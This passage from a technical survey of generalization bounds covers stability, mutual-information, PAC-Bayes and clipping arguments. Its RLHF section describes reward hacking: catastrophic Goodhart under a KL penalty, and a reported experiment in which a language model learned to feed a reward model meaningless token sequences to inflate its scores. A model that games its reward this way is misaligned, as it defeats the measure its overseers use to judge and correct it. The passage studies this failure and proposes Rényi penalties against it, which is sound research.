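Replacing Zᵢ with Z′ᵢ changes the risk by at most β, because it changes the loss at every test point by at most β. The n − 1 points that stay in the sample change the empirical risk by at most β in total. The remaining term is the difference between one hypothesis's loss on Zᵢ and another's on Z′ᵢ, divided by n. Stability does not bound this difference because the points are different, so the only available bound is M. The gap therefore changes by at most 2β + M/n.

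The expected gap is at most β. Since Z′ᵢ is independent of S, the expected risk is the expected loss of A(S) on Z′ᵢ. Exchanging the names of Zᵢ and Z′ᵢ shows that the expected loss of A(S) on its own training point Zᵢ equals the expected loss on Z′ᵢ of the hypothesis trained with Z′ᵢ in place of Zᵢ. The two hypotheses come from samples that differ in one point, so their losses on Z′ᵢ differ by at most β. With probability at least 1 − δ,

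D(S) ≤ β + (2nβ + M) √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Setting β = 0 gives the one-sided Hoeffding margin for a fixed hypothesis, so the bound depends on M no matter how stable the algorithm is. The table shows the bound for M = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Data points | β = 1/n | β = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0037 | 2.4 |

When β = 1/n, the bound is about three times the Hoeffding margin and shrinks like 1/√n. When β = 1/√n, as for the penalized learner with λ = 1/√n, the bound never falls below the largest possible loss, even though the expected gap is at most 0.001 with a million data points.

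### Removing the factor √n

The stability term in this bound is of order β√(n ln(1/δ)), a factor of √n above the expected gap. Feldman and Vondrák reduced this term in 2018 and 2019, and Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy reduced it again in 2020. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed the last factor of ln n in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2026). The table omits constants, and each bound also has a sampling term of order M√(ln(1/δ)/n).

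| Year | Stability term | Order for β = 1/√n and fixed δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | β√(n ln(1/δ)) | constant |
| 2018 | √(βM ln(1/δ)) | n^(−1/4) |
| 2019 | β ln(n) ln(n/δ) | (ln n)²/√n |
| 2020 | β ln(n) ln(1/δ) | (ln n)/√n |
| 2026 | β ln(1/δ) | 1/√n |

With constants, the 2026 result is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

|D(S)| ≤ e · ( 33β ln(e²/δ) + M √( 2 ln(e²/δ) / n ) ).

For a million data points, M = 1, δ = 0.05 and β = 1/√n, this bound is 0.46, compared with 2.4 for the 2002 bound. With β = 1/√n, it is smaller than the 2002 bound only from about 34,000 data points. With β = 1/n and a million data points, the 2002 bound is better, at 0.0037 compared with 0.0090. *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) allows each data point its own sensitivity, and the stability term then depends on the root mean square of the sensitivities instead of the largest.

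A small example shows where the linear dependence on ln(1/δ) comes from. Let the data be random signs with sum T, and let the loss of the learned hypothesis at a point x be C − βTx/2 for some constant C. Replacing one sign changes T by at most 2, so the algorithm is uniformly stable with parameter β. The risk is C and the empirical risk is C − βT²/(2n), so the gap is βT²/(2n). Since T/√n is nearly standard normal, the gap is sub-exponential. It exceeds 1.9β in 5% of samples and 12β in one sample in a million.

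The losses in this example spread over an interval of width nβ, but large gaps can also occur under a tighter limit on the loss. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) constructs a learner with losses between 0 and M. For every p between 1 and a constant multiple of n, its gap is at least a constant times the smaller of M and βp + M√(p/n), with probability at least exp(−p). The learner uses exponentially many random-sign features and gives weight to any feature whose sum over the training sample is extreme. Such a feature looks predictive on the sample but averages out on new data. Any improvement on the 2026 rate must therefore use more information about the algorithm than β and M.

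### Where an unbounded loss breaks the argument

Suppose the penalized learner has λ = 1, the loss is absolute error and the labels are normally distributed. Then β is still at most 1/n, because that bound depends on the slope of the loss, not its size. But replacing one label can change the empirical risk by any amount, so the gap does not have bounded differences and McDiarmid's inequality does not apply. For squared error, which is not Lipschitz, β itself is infinite. Bousquet and Elisseeff assume bounded labels in their regression examples.

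The sample average still fluctuates even if the proof avoids McDiarmid's inequality. A learner that always returns the same hypothesis has β = 0, but its gap is the error of a sample mean, which can be large when the loss is heavy-tailed.

The same fluctuation appears for every learner. Let f̄(z) be the expected loss at z of a hypothesis trained on a separate sample. In *Algorithmic Stability I*, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen split the gap into the sampling error of f̄ and a remainder that stability controls. Since f̄ does not depend on the training data, its sampling error is the error of an average of n independent variables.

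This split leads to a repair when β is finite. In the proof of the 2026 bound, M limits only the sampling error of f̄, and the remainder needs only β. If f̄(Z) is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, we can therefore use the general Hoeffding inequality for the sampling error, which gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|D(S)| ≤ 90β ln(15/δ) + σ √( 2 ln(4/δ) / n ).

With β = 1/n, σ = 1, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.0035. The penalized learner with absolute error meets the condition if the labels are sub-Gaussian, because its predictions stay between −1/2 and 1/2, which keeps f̄ within 1/2 of the label's absolute value. When β is infinite, the bound gives no information and the stability condition has to change.

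### Almost-everywhere stability

In *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (2013, first appeared in 2002), Kutin and Niyogi allow a small set of exceptions. They require that, with probability at least 1 − η over a random sample and a random replacement point, the loss at every test point changes by at most β.

For example, a learner might keep whichever of two fixed classifiers makes fewer errors on the sample. If the two are nearly tied, replacing one data point can reverse the choice, so β = 1 under uniform stability. But if their risks are 0.3 and 0.4 and their errors are independent, replacing one point reverses the choice with probability below one in a million at n = 1,000, and that probability falls exponentially in n. Outside the exceptional set of samples where the choice reverses, β = 0.

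Suppose β = λ/n and η = exp(−Kn) for constants λ and K, and losses lie between 0 and M. Then for large enough n,

P( |D(S)| > t ) ≤ 4 exp( −nt² / (160(2λ + M)²) ),

provided that t lies between a lower limit of order 1/n and a constant upper limit. The margin is of order √(ln(1/δ)/n), but the upper limit on t means that δ can't be smaller than about exp(−cn) for some constant c. With λ = M = 1, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 0.079. Kutin and Niyogi also prove a version that compares losses only on the training points and the replacement point, with a larger constant.

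The exceptional set has to be exponentially small because an algorithm can behave arbitrarily badly on it. A learner might memorize the data whenever the sample falls in a set of probability η/2 and return a fixed hypothesis otherwise. The gap is then large with probability η/2, so no tail bound can be smaller than η/2.

This rules out many sub-Gaussian problems even without the assumption that M is finite. Suppose the learner predicts the average of standard normal labels and the loss is absolute error. Replacing a label y by y′ changes the loss at a test point by up to |y − y′|/n. To keep the probability that |y − y′| exceeds λ as small as exp(−Kn), λ must grow like 2√(Kn), but the theorem requires a constant λ.

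### Total Lipschitz stability

Instead of setting rare large changes aside, Kontorovich lets the permitted change grow with the distance between the old data point and the new one. An algorithm is totally Lipschitz stable with parameter β if moving any training point, or the test point, by a distance d changes the loss by at most βd. The gap is then Lipschitz with constant 3β in l1 distance. If a data point has a finite subgaussian diameter Δ, Kontorovich's concentration inequality gives

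P( D(S) > b + ε ) ≤ exp( −ε² / (18nβ²Δ²) ),

where b is an upper bound on the expected gap.

Kontorovich bounds the expected gap by b = β²Δ²/2, which can be too small. With a single training point Z₁ and the loss β|Z₁ − z|, the empirical risk is zero and the expected gap is β times the expected distance between two data points. For small β, this exceeds β²Δ²/2. The argument that swaps Zᵢ and Z′ᵢ gives a valid b equal to β times that expected distance, which is at most βΔ.

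The single constant causes a bigger problem. The bound shrinks at the rate 1/√n only if β is of order 1/n, but β also limits how fast the loss changes with the test point. Under absolute error, moving a test label by 1 can change the loss by 1, so β is at least 1 and the bound is useless. We can avoid this by using one constant β for the training points and another, β′, for the test point. The gap is then Lipschitz with constant 2β + β′/n, and the same concentration inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

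D(S) ≤ βΔ + (2nβ + β′) Δ √( 2 ln(1/δ) / n ).

The second term is the same as Bousquet and Elisseeff's up to a factor of 2, with β measured per unit of distance and M replaced by β′Δ. Like theirs, it does not shrink as n grows if β = 1/√n. A learner that predicts the average of standard normal labels has β = 1/n, β′ = 1 and Δ = √2. At δ = 0.05, its bound is 0.33 for n = 1,000 and 0.010 for n = 1,000,000. Kontorovich left open whether common algorithms such as regularized regression satisfy his definition of stability.

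*Algorithmic Stability Unleashed* (Li, Zhu and Liu, 2024) extends this approach to sub-Weibull diameters, which can have heavier tails but must still have finite moments of every order.

### Stability with finitely many moments

Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Stability beyond bounded differences*, require only moments up to some order p ≥ 2. In place of a distance they use two functions. Replacing a training point Z by Z′ may change the loss at any test point by at most βH(Z, Z′), and moving the test point from z to z′ may change the loss by at most β′G(z, z′). Write ‖H‖ₚ for the p-th root of E[H^p]. Up to constants that depend on p, with probability at least 1 − δ, |D(S)| is at most the sum of

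- β‖H‖₁, which bounds the expected gap,
- (β‖H‖₂ √n + β′‖G‖₂/√n) · √ln(1/δ), the Gaussian part,
- (β‖H‖ₚ n^(1/p) + β′‖G‖ₚ n^(1/p − 1)) · δ^(−1/p), the polynomial part.

The polynomial part accounts for the possibility that one extreme data point produces the whole deviation, as in a sum of power-law variables. For β = 1/n and fixed δ, the bound shrinks like 1/√n. The bound tends to zero only if β falls faster than 1/√n, whereas for bounded losses and uniform stability any β that tends to zero is enough.

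The table applies the concentration inequality behind this result, with its constants for p = 3, to a learner that predicts the average label under absolute error. The sample has a million points, the labels have standard deviation 1, and the third-moment norm of the difference between two labels is 2. For normal labels, the middle column gives the two-constant bound above.

| δ | Normal labels, subgaussian diameter | Third moment only |
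|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.15 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.022 | 0.44 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.027 | 2.1 |

At δ = 0.05, nearly all of the 0.15 comes from the Gaussian part, whose constant is about 16. At δ = 10⁻⁹, the polynomial part contributes 1.8 of the 2.1.

Lei and colleagues tested whether such a polynomial tail occurs by simulating ridge regression, which is least squares with a squared-length penalty, on 500 or 1,000 data points with power-law noise. If the probability that the gap exceeds y falls like y^(−q), dividing it by the probability that the gap exceeds 1.5y gives 1.5^q. In 50,000 simulated samples, this ratio first rose with y, as it would for a Gaussian tail, and then settled near 1.5^(ν/2), where ν is the tail exponent of the noise. This is the tail one would expect from a single extreme loss, because squaring an error halves its tail exponent.

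However, ridge regression with unbounded labels does not satisfy the assumptions of their theorem. Changing a training point changes the squared error at a test point by an amount that grows with the test label, so no function of the old and new training points alone can bound the change. The simulation therefore supports the shape of the tail, but the theorem covers losses such as absolute error.

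## Bounds based on mutual information and KL divergence

A stability bound depends on how much the learned hypothesis can change when one data point changes. Another family of bounds uses the mutual information between the hypothesis W and the training sample S, which measures how much W reveals about S.

The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q, written KL(P‖Q), is the expected value of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) when x follows P. It is never negative, and it is zero only if P = Q. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.082 nats from a fair one. For comparison, the result of one fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats of information.

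The mutual information I is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of (W, S), where each hypothesis W is paired with the sample S that produced it, and the product distribution, where W is paired with an independent sample. A learner that ignores the data has I = 0, and a learner that chooses among K hypotheses has I ≤ ln K.

### Change of measure

Donsker and Varadhan's inequality limits the expected value of a function F under P by its behaviour under Q:

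E_P[F] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[exp(F)].

The proof uses tilting, like the proof of Hoeffding's lemma. Let Q′ be the distribution that multiplies each probability under Q by exp(F) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Then ln(Q′(x)/Q(x)) equals F(x) − ln E_Q[exp(F)], and taking the expected value under P gives

E_P[F] − ln E_Q[exp(F)] = KL(P‖Q) − KL(P‖Q′).

Since KL(P‖Q′) is at least zero, the inequality follows.

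Now suppose X has mean zero under Q and is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ. With F = λX, the inequality becomes λE_P[X] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + λ²σ²/2, and the best λ gives

E_P[X] ≤ σ √( 2 KL(P‖Q) ).

Normal variables attain this limit. Shifting the mean of a standard normal variable from 0 to m produces a KL divergence of exactly m²/2.

### The bound on the expected gap

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, used this inequality to bound the expected generalization gap. Let P be the joint distribution of (W, S), let Q be the product distribution, and let F be λ times the gap R(W) − R̂(W). Under Q the sample is unrelated to the hypothesis. For each fixed hypothesis w, the gap is therefore the error of an average of n independent losses. If every hypothesis has a sub-Gaussian loss with the same σ, the MGF of this error is at most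 exp(λ²σ²/(2n)). The limit doesn't depend on w, so it still holds after averaging over the random hypothesis. The change-of-measure inequality then gives

expected gap ≤ σ √( 2I / n ).

With σ = 1, I = 50 nats and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.1. Fifty nats is about the information in 72 fair coin tosses, or in a uniformly random choice among 5 × 10²¹ hypotheses.

A small expected generalization gap doesn't make large gaps exponentially rare. Suppose a learner with n = 10,000 samples ignores the data in 95% of runs, and in the other 5% picks the hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk among e¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses with independent standard normal losses. The mutual information I between the data and the chosen hypothesis is at most 50 nats, but the gap is about 0.45 in 5% of runs. Xu and Raginsky's high-probability bound therefore depends on I/δ. With I = 50 and the same n and σ, the bound's margin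 at δ = 0.05 is 0.90.

PAC-Bayesian bounds recover the logarithm of 1/δ, although only for the average gap of a randomized learner. The learner fixes a reference distribution Q over hypotheses before seeing the data, and for each sample the algorithm returns a distribution P over hypotheses. Applying the change-of-measure inequality to each sample separately, and Markov's inequality to the average of exp(λ · gap) under Q, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

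average gap under P ≤ ( KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ + λσ²/(2n).

With KL(P‖Q) = 50, δ = 0.05, σ = 1 and n = 10,000, the best λ is 1,030 and the bound is 0.10. But λ must not depend on the sample, and the best λ does, because it depends on the KL divergence. If the KL divergence turns out to be 200, λ = 1,030 gives a bound of 0.25, while the best λ would give 0.20. Banerjee and Montúfar (2021), in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*, point out that two published bounds are wrong because they optimize λ without adding a term to account for it. A union bound over a grid of λ values fixes this and adds only a small term.

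### A random hypothesis can have a heavier tail

Xu and Raginsky argue differently in their written proof. They correctly note that for each fixed w, the empirical risk is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ/√n. They then conclude that the empirical risk of a randomly drawn hypothesis on a sample independent of it is also sub-Gaussian with the same parameter.

Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019) show in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* that f(W, S) need not be sub-Gaussian even when f(w, S) is sub-Gaussian for every fixed w. In their example, S is standard normal, W is Cauchy and independent of S, and f(w, s) = w + s. For each fixed w, f(w, S) is normal with variance 1, so it is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1. But f(W, S) has no finite mean, because W has none.

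The step fails because the sub-Gaussian condition subtracts a variable's mean, and each hypothesis has its own mean. The variance shows the same effect:

variance of f(W, S) = average variance for a fixed W + variance of the means across W.

The flawed argument counts only the average variance for a fixed W and omits how the means vary with W. In learning, these means are the risks of the hypotheses, and a learner has no reason to use data unless the risks differ.

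The step also fails for bounded losses. Suppose one hypothesis always has loss 0 and another always has loss 1, and W is equally likely to be either. The empirical risk of W is then 0 or 1 with equal probability for every n. Its smallest valid sub-Gaussian parameter is 1/2, but the step would give 0.005 for n = 10,000.

The bound on the expected gap still holds because its proof uses only the difference between the empirical risk and the risk of the same hypothesis. Negrea and colleagues subtract the mean for each w before applying the change-of-measure inequality, as in the derivation above. In their example, this leaves f(W, S) − W = S, which is standard normal whatever W is.

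### Two versions of the sub-Gaussian assumption

Authors therefore have to say which variable they assume to be sub-Gaussian. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, state their result under two separate assumptions. Either the loss ℓ(w, Z) is sub-Gaussian for each fixed w, or ℓ(W, Z) is sub-Gaussian when W and Z follow the product distribution. They also replace I by the mutual information between W and each single data point, and under either assumption

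expected gap ≤ average over i of σ √( 2 I(W; Zᵢ) ).

This bound is never worse than the one based on the whole sample, because for independent data the n terms I(W; Zᵢ) add up to at most I, and the average of square roots is at most the square root of the average.

Neither assumption implies the other. Negrea's example satisfies the fixed-hypothesis version and violates the product version. Squared loss can do the reverse. Let the data be standard normal and let W be their average, so that the loss is (W − Z)². To bound how far the risk exceeds the empirical risk, we need only the MGF of the risk minus the loss, for positive λ. For a fixed w,

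ln E[exp(λ(R(w) − ℓ(w, Z)))] = λ − ½ ln(1 + 2λ) + 2λ²w²/(1 + 2λ) ≤ λ²(1 + 2w²).

This is a one-sided sub-Gaussian condition with σ² = 2 + 4w². No smaller σ² is valid, since 2 + 4w² is the variance of the loss. σ is about 20 for w = 10 and has no upper limit, so no single σ covers every w. Under the product distribution, W − Z is normal with variance 1 + 1/n, and the same calculation gives σ² = 2(1 + 1/n)². The random hypothesis W is usually close to zero, so the hypotheses with very large σ hardly matter.

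| Example | Each fixed hypothesis | Random hypothesis, unrelated data |
|---|---|---|
| w + s, with W Cauchy | σ = 1 | no finite mean |
| Squared loss, W the average of normal data (lower tail) | σ² = 2 + 4w², no common value | σ² = 2(1 + 1/n)² |
| Any loss between a and b | σ = (b−a)/2 | σ = (b−a)/2 |

*Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023) also works through squared loss on normal data. Its starting theorem has separate conditions for positive and negative λ, and each must hold only on an interval. The squared loss needs this flexibility because its upper tail is only sub-exponential under both versions.

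In this example, the mutual information between W and the whole sample is infinite because W is an exact average of continuous data. The mutual information between W and one data point is ½ ln(n/(n−1)), or about 1/(2n). For n = 100, the resulting bound on the expected gap is 0.14, while the true expected gap is 2/n = 0.02. The bound shrinks like 1/√n, while the true gap shrinks like 1/n.

For losses in [a, b], both versions hold with σ = (b−a)/2 by Hoeffding's lemma, although the smallest valid σ can differ. With the two constant hypotheses above, it is 0 for each fixed hypothesis and 1/2 under the product distribution. More generally, if the losses are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ for each fixed w and all the risks lie in an interval of width B, the product version holds with σ² + B²/4 in place of σ². The product version does not imply the fixed-hypothesis version, even when the risks are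 bounded. Suppose the loss is w·Z, where Z is a fair random sign, and W is standard normal. Every risk is 0 and the product version holds with σ = 1, but the loss of a fixed w has parameter |w|, so no single σ works for every hypothesis.

### Pairing each training point with an unused one

Since I can be infinite, Steinke and Zakynthinou proposed conditional mutual information. Imagine drawing n pairs of data points. A fair coin for each pair decides which point goes into the training sample, and the other stays unused. Conditional mutual information measures how much the hypothesis reveals about the coins to someone who knows all 2n points. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, describe this as identifying the training data instead of measuring all the information the hypothesis contains about them. Each coin carries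 at most ln 2 nats, so the total is at most n ln 2. For losses between 0 and 1, as Banerjee and Montúfar report,

expected gap ≤ √( 2 · (conditional mutual information) / n ).

The proof fixes the 2n data points. Let dᵢ(w) be the difference between the two losses of hypothesis w in pair i. The average loss on the unused points minus the average loss on the training points is then the average of the dᵢ(w), with the coins determining each sign. If the coins were independent of w, the signs would be independent and fair, and Hoeffding's lemma would bound the MGF of the average by exp(λ²V(w)/(2n)), where V(w) is the mean of the dᵢ(w)². If every |dᵢ(w)| is at most 1, then V(w) is at most 1 and the change-of-measure inequality gives the bound.

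The proof uses only the difference between the two losses in each pair, so the losses may be unbounded. For example, suppose the loss is absolute error, the labels lie between 0 and 1, and the prediction can be any real number but doesn't depend on the input. The loss then has no upper limit, but the two losses in a pair never differ by more than 1. Wang and Mao (2024) make the same point in *Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information* for any loss that is Lipschitz in the data, provided the data points stay within a bounded distance of each other.

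Without a limit on the differences, V(w) takes the place of σ², and it depends on both the hypothesis and the pairs. Assuming that the loss is sub-Gaussian for each fixed w doesn't bound V(w), because that condition is on an average over the data, while the proof holds the pairs fixed. Averaging over the pairs too doesn't help, because the learner has seen half of the points before choosing W. In the earlier class, each hypothesis's loss is the absolute value of one of infinitely many independent normal coordinates. Every loss is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, yet V(w) is unbounded over the class for any set of pairs.

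Negrea and colleagues face the same obstacle with a bound that compares the learner's output with a forecast of that output based on part of the data. They state the bound only for bounded losses, because the remaining data stay fixed while the hypothesis varies.

Wang and Mao handle unbounded differences by truncation. They use mutual information for differences below a cutoff, and bound the rest with a moment of the difference and another measure of dependence. In the simplest case, with the cutoff at zero, the expected gap is at most the average over the pairs of

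√E[dᵢ(W)²] · √(χ²-information between dᵢ(W) and the coin).

The χ²-information is the expected value, under the product distribution, of (r − 1)², where r is the ratio of the joint probability to the product probability. Since the coin is fair, r is at most 2, so the χ²-information is at most 1. The bound is finite whenever the losses of the learned hypothesis have finite second moments, but it doesn't shrink if the coins can still be inferred from the differences as n grows.

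Even for bounded losses, pairing doesn't cover every learner that generalizes. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give an example where most bounds based on KL divergence fail but uniform stability succeeds.

### Heavy-tailed rewards under a KL penalty

The change-of-measure inequality also applies when someone deliberately changes a distribution to raise an average. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust a language model to earn higher rewards. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, called the base policy, is meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. If the reward is σ-sub-Gaussian under the base policy, its mean can rise by at most σ√(2 KL).

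Suppose instead that the reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³ under the base policy, for t ≥ 1. Rewards above 10⁶ then have probability 10⁻¹⁸. Let a new policy raise that probability to 0.001 and reduce all other probabilities in proportion. The KL divergence is

0.001 · ln(0.001/10⁻¹⁸) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) = 0.034.

The mean reward rises by about 1,500, because one answer in a thousand now has a reward above 10⁶, and such rewards average 1.5 × 10⁶. If the reward were sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, its mean could rise by at most 0.26 at the same KL divergence. The gap grows as the threshold increases.

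| Threshold | New probability above it | KL divergence | Rise in mean reward | Limit for a sub-Gaussian reward, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻³ | 0.034 | 1,500 | 0.26 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00050 | 15,000 | 0.032 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0000066 | 150,000 | 0.0036 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for every heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, a distribution can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original and an arbitrarily large mean reward. They raise the probability that the reward exceeds t to c/t, which increases the mean by at least about c. For large t, the KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/P(reward > t)), where P is the original distribution. Because the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the KL divergence tends to zero as t grows, for any fixed c.

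The construction carries over to language models. The new policy multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on its reward, so the KL divergence between the new and original policies equals the KL divergence between their reward distributions. A model that generates text one token at a time can reproduce any distribution over answers.

Suppose the reward is the sum of a true utility V and an error X. If V is light-tailed and X is heavy-tailed, then as the KL divergence tends to zero, the mean of V must return to its base value, while the mean reward can grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

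The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty weight, reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow, which might also raise utility. They think the failure is more likely if developers cap the KL divergence.

A light-tailed error is much safer if it is independent of the utility. The best policy under a KL penalty tilts the base policy by the exponential of the reward. If the error X and the utility V are independent and normally distributed, this tilts each distribution separately, so the mean utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

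The independence of X and V matters, though. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, the utility V is standard normal, and the error X is normal with variance 4 if V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Among answers with very high total reward, nearly all have a large error and a V in that interval. The average utility of these answers tends to 1, not to 0 as they state, because a higher V makes it easier to pass the reward threshold. Average utility still stops growing as the threshold rises.

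Kwa and colleagues also tested whether open reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two reward models, and 16,000 sequences from Llama 7B-chat with one of them, Starling 7B-alpha. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one for 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base policy and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03.

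Random samples of this size can miss the values that matter, as with the rare large loss earlier. If a reward model's scores looked normal except for one answer in a billion that gets a million, giving such answers a probability of 0.001 would add only 0.013 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by 1,000. The search for high scores tests for this problem better, although it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

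### Rényi divergence as a penalty

KL divergence is a weak constraint here because it uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. In the first row of the table, the new policy makes the extreme answers 10¹⁵ times as likely. The logarithm of that ratio is 34.5, which is multiplied by the new probability of 0.001, so these answers add only 0.0345 to the KL divergence.

The Rényi divergence of order α, for α > 1, is

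D_α(P‖Q) = ln E_P[ (P/Q)^(α−1) ] / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α tends to the KL divergence as α approaches 1 and never decreases as α grows. At order 2, it averages the ratio before taking the logarithm. For the policy in the first row, the order-2 divergence is 27.6, compared with 0.034 for the KL divergence.

At order 2, a finite variance is enough for a guarantee. The change in the mean is the expected value under Q of (X − E_Q[X]) · (P/Q − 1). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if X has standard deviation s under Q,

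E_P[X] − E_Q[X] ≤ s √( exp(D₂) − 1 ).

The power-law reward has s = 0.87, so a policy with D₂ = 0.034 can raise its mean by at most 0.16.

Zhang and colleagues propose Rényi divergences both for this penalty and for generalization bounds. They show that the KL-based theory also fails when an algorithm selects data. Suppose an algorithm selects one of n independent variables, each the square of an exponential variable with mean 1. With probability 1/ln n it picks the largest, and otherwise it picks one at random. For n = 10⁶, the mutual information between the selection and the data is 0.74 nats, and the selected value exceeds the variables' mean by 15 on average. For n = 10¹², the mutual information is 0.84 nats and the excess is 29. As n increases, the excess grows without bound while the mutual information stays bounded.

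Their guarantee for RLHF covers sub-Weibull rewards. If the centred reward has sub-Weibull norm C with parameter θ, then

rise in mean reward ≤ C ( 2^(1/θ) · (D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2 ),

where c depends on α and θ. The theorem rules out unlimited gains at a fixed divergence. It doesn't cover the power-law example, whose tail is heavier than any sub-Weibull tail. It is also loose for small changes. For θ = 1/2 and α = 2, the right-hand side is at least 8.9C even when the two policies are identical.

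Zhang and colleagues also bound the gain from best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest reward. This makes no answer more than n times as likely, so every Rényi divergence is at most ln n. With the power-law reward and n = 100, the KL divergence is 3.6 and the mean rises by only 4.8. The policy in the first row of the table raises the mean by 1,500 with about a hundredth of that KL divergence.

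In their experiments, they trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B to maximize the scores of a small reward model, and tracked its progress with a larger reward model not used in training. They compared a KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each training reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of the answers, and if the original scores are sub-Gaussian, the new ones are sub-Weibull with θ between 1/5 and 1/3.

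With these transformed rewards and the KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, while the larger model's score rose and then collapsed. With the Rényi penalties, the larger model's score typically rose and levelled off. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the rewards instead of transforming them led to the same pattern.

In another experiment, which used no artificial transformation, Qwen3-1.7B learned to attack a reward model directly by sending it token sequences that need not form meaningful text. Under the KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. With orders 2 and 4, both scores rose and stabilized.

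These results support the explanation that rare extreme rewards cause the failure. But Zhang and colleagues used the same penalty weight for every order, and a policy's Rényi divergence is at least as large as its KL divergence. The higher orders therefore also imposed a stronger penalty, which could explain part of the added stability. The evaluation relied on other reward models, so it doesn't show whether people would have preferred the resulting answers.

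## Restoring a guarantee when the assumptions fail

If the losses fail one of the checks, an evaluator can change the loss, the estimator, the rate or the statement to be proved. The loss is the easiest to change, because clipping makes it bounded.

### Clipping the loss

Clipping at B replaces each loss L by the smaller of L and B. Hoeffding's inequality then covers the average of the clipped losses, but their expected value is below the risk. The difference is the bias of clipping, the expected value of the part of L above B. Suppose the loss is non-negative and v = E[L²] is its second moment. Since (L − 2B)² is never negative, L² − 4BL + 4B² ≥ 0, and dividing by 4B gives

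L − B ≤ L²/(4B).

The right-hand side is also at least zero when L is below B, so the bias is at most v/(4B). The bias equals this bound when the loss is always 0 or 2B.

Write t = ln(2/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the clipped average differs from the risk by at most

B√( t/(2n) ) + v/(4B).

The sum is smallest at B = ½√v · (2n/t)^(1/4), where it equals √v · (t/(2n))^(1/4). The error shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

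Bernstein's inequality does better, because the variance of the clipped loss is at most v however large B is. The total error is then at most

√( 2vt/n ) + 2Bt/(3n) + v/(4B).

With Bernstein's inequality, B appears in the sampling error with a factor of 1/n instead of 1/√n, so the evaluator can use a much higher clipping level. The best choice is B = √(3nv/(8t)), which keeps the total error at or below 2.24√(vt/n), the usual n^(−1/2) rate. For v = 1 and δ = 0.05, the Bernstein bound is 0.14 at n = 1,000 and 0.0043 at n = 1,000,000, compared with 0.21 and 0.037 for the Hoeffding bound.

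The evaluator must fix B in advance and know an upper bound on v, which cannot be verified from any sample. If the losses are sequentially dependent, Azuma's inequality applies to the clipped losses, but the bound on v must then hold conditional on every possible history.

A bound on the clipped loss doesn't account for the part of a loss above B. The system that fails once in 100,000 uses, with a loss of 100,000 each time, has a risk of 1 and v = 100,000. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the best B is about 3,190. The clipped loss then has a risk of 0.032, so clipping removes 97% of the risk. Adding the bias gives a valid bound on the full risk, but its margin is 43, while the risk itself is only 1.

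When rare large losses are the concern, an evaluator may care less about the risk than about the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases. In the example, the worst 0.1% of uses have an average loss of 1,000 before clipping and 32 after it. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) describes CVaR as a common objective for such problems and its statistical behaviour under heavy tails as poorly understood.

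If the tails are light, the noise can be clipped in the proof without changing the algorithm. Attia and Koren do this for stochastic gradient descent, which minimizes a function by following noisy estimates of its slope. Suppose the function is convex with slope at most 1 on a region of diameter 1. After a million steps with noise of length at most 1, the function's value at the average iterate is within 0.0053 of its minimum with probability 95%. If the length of the noise instead exceeds t with probability at most 2exp(−t²) at every query, their reduction gives a bound of 0.082. A reduction this general must lose a logarithmic factor, since it also has to cover the maximum of n sub-Gaussian variables.

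### The median of means

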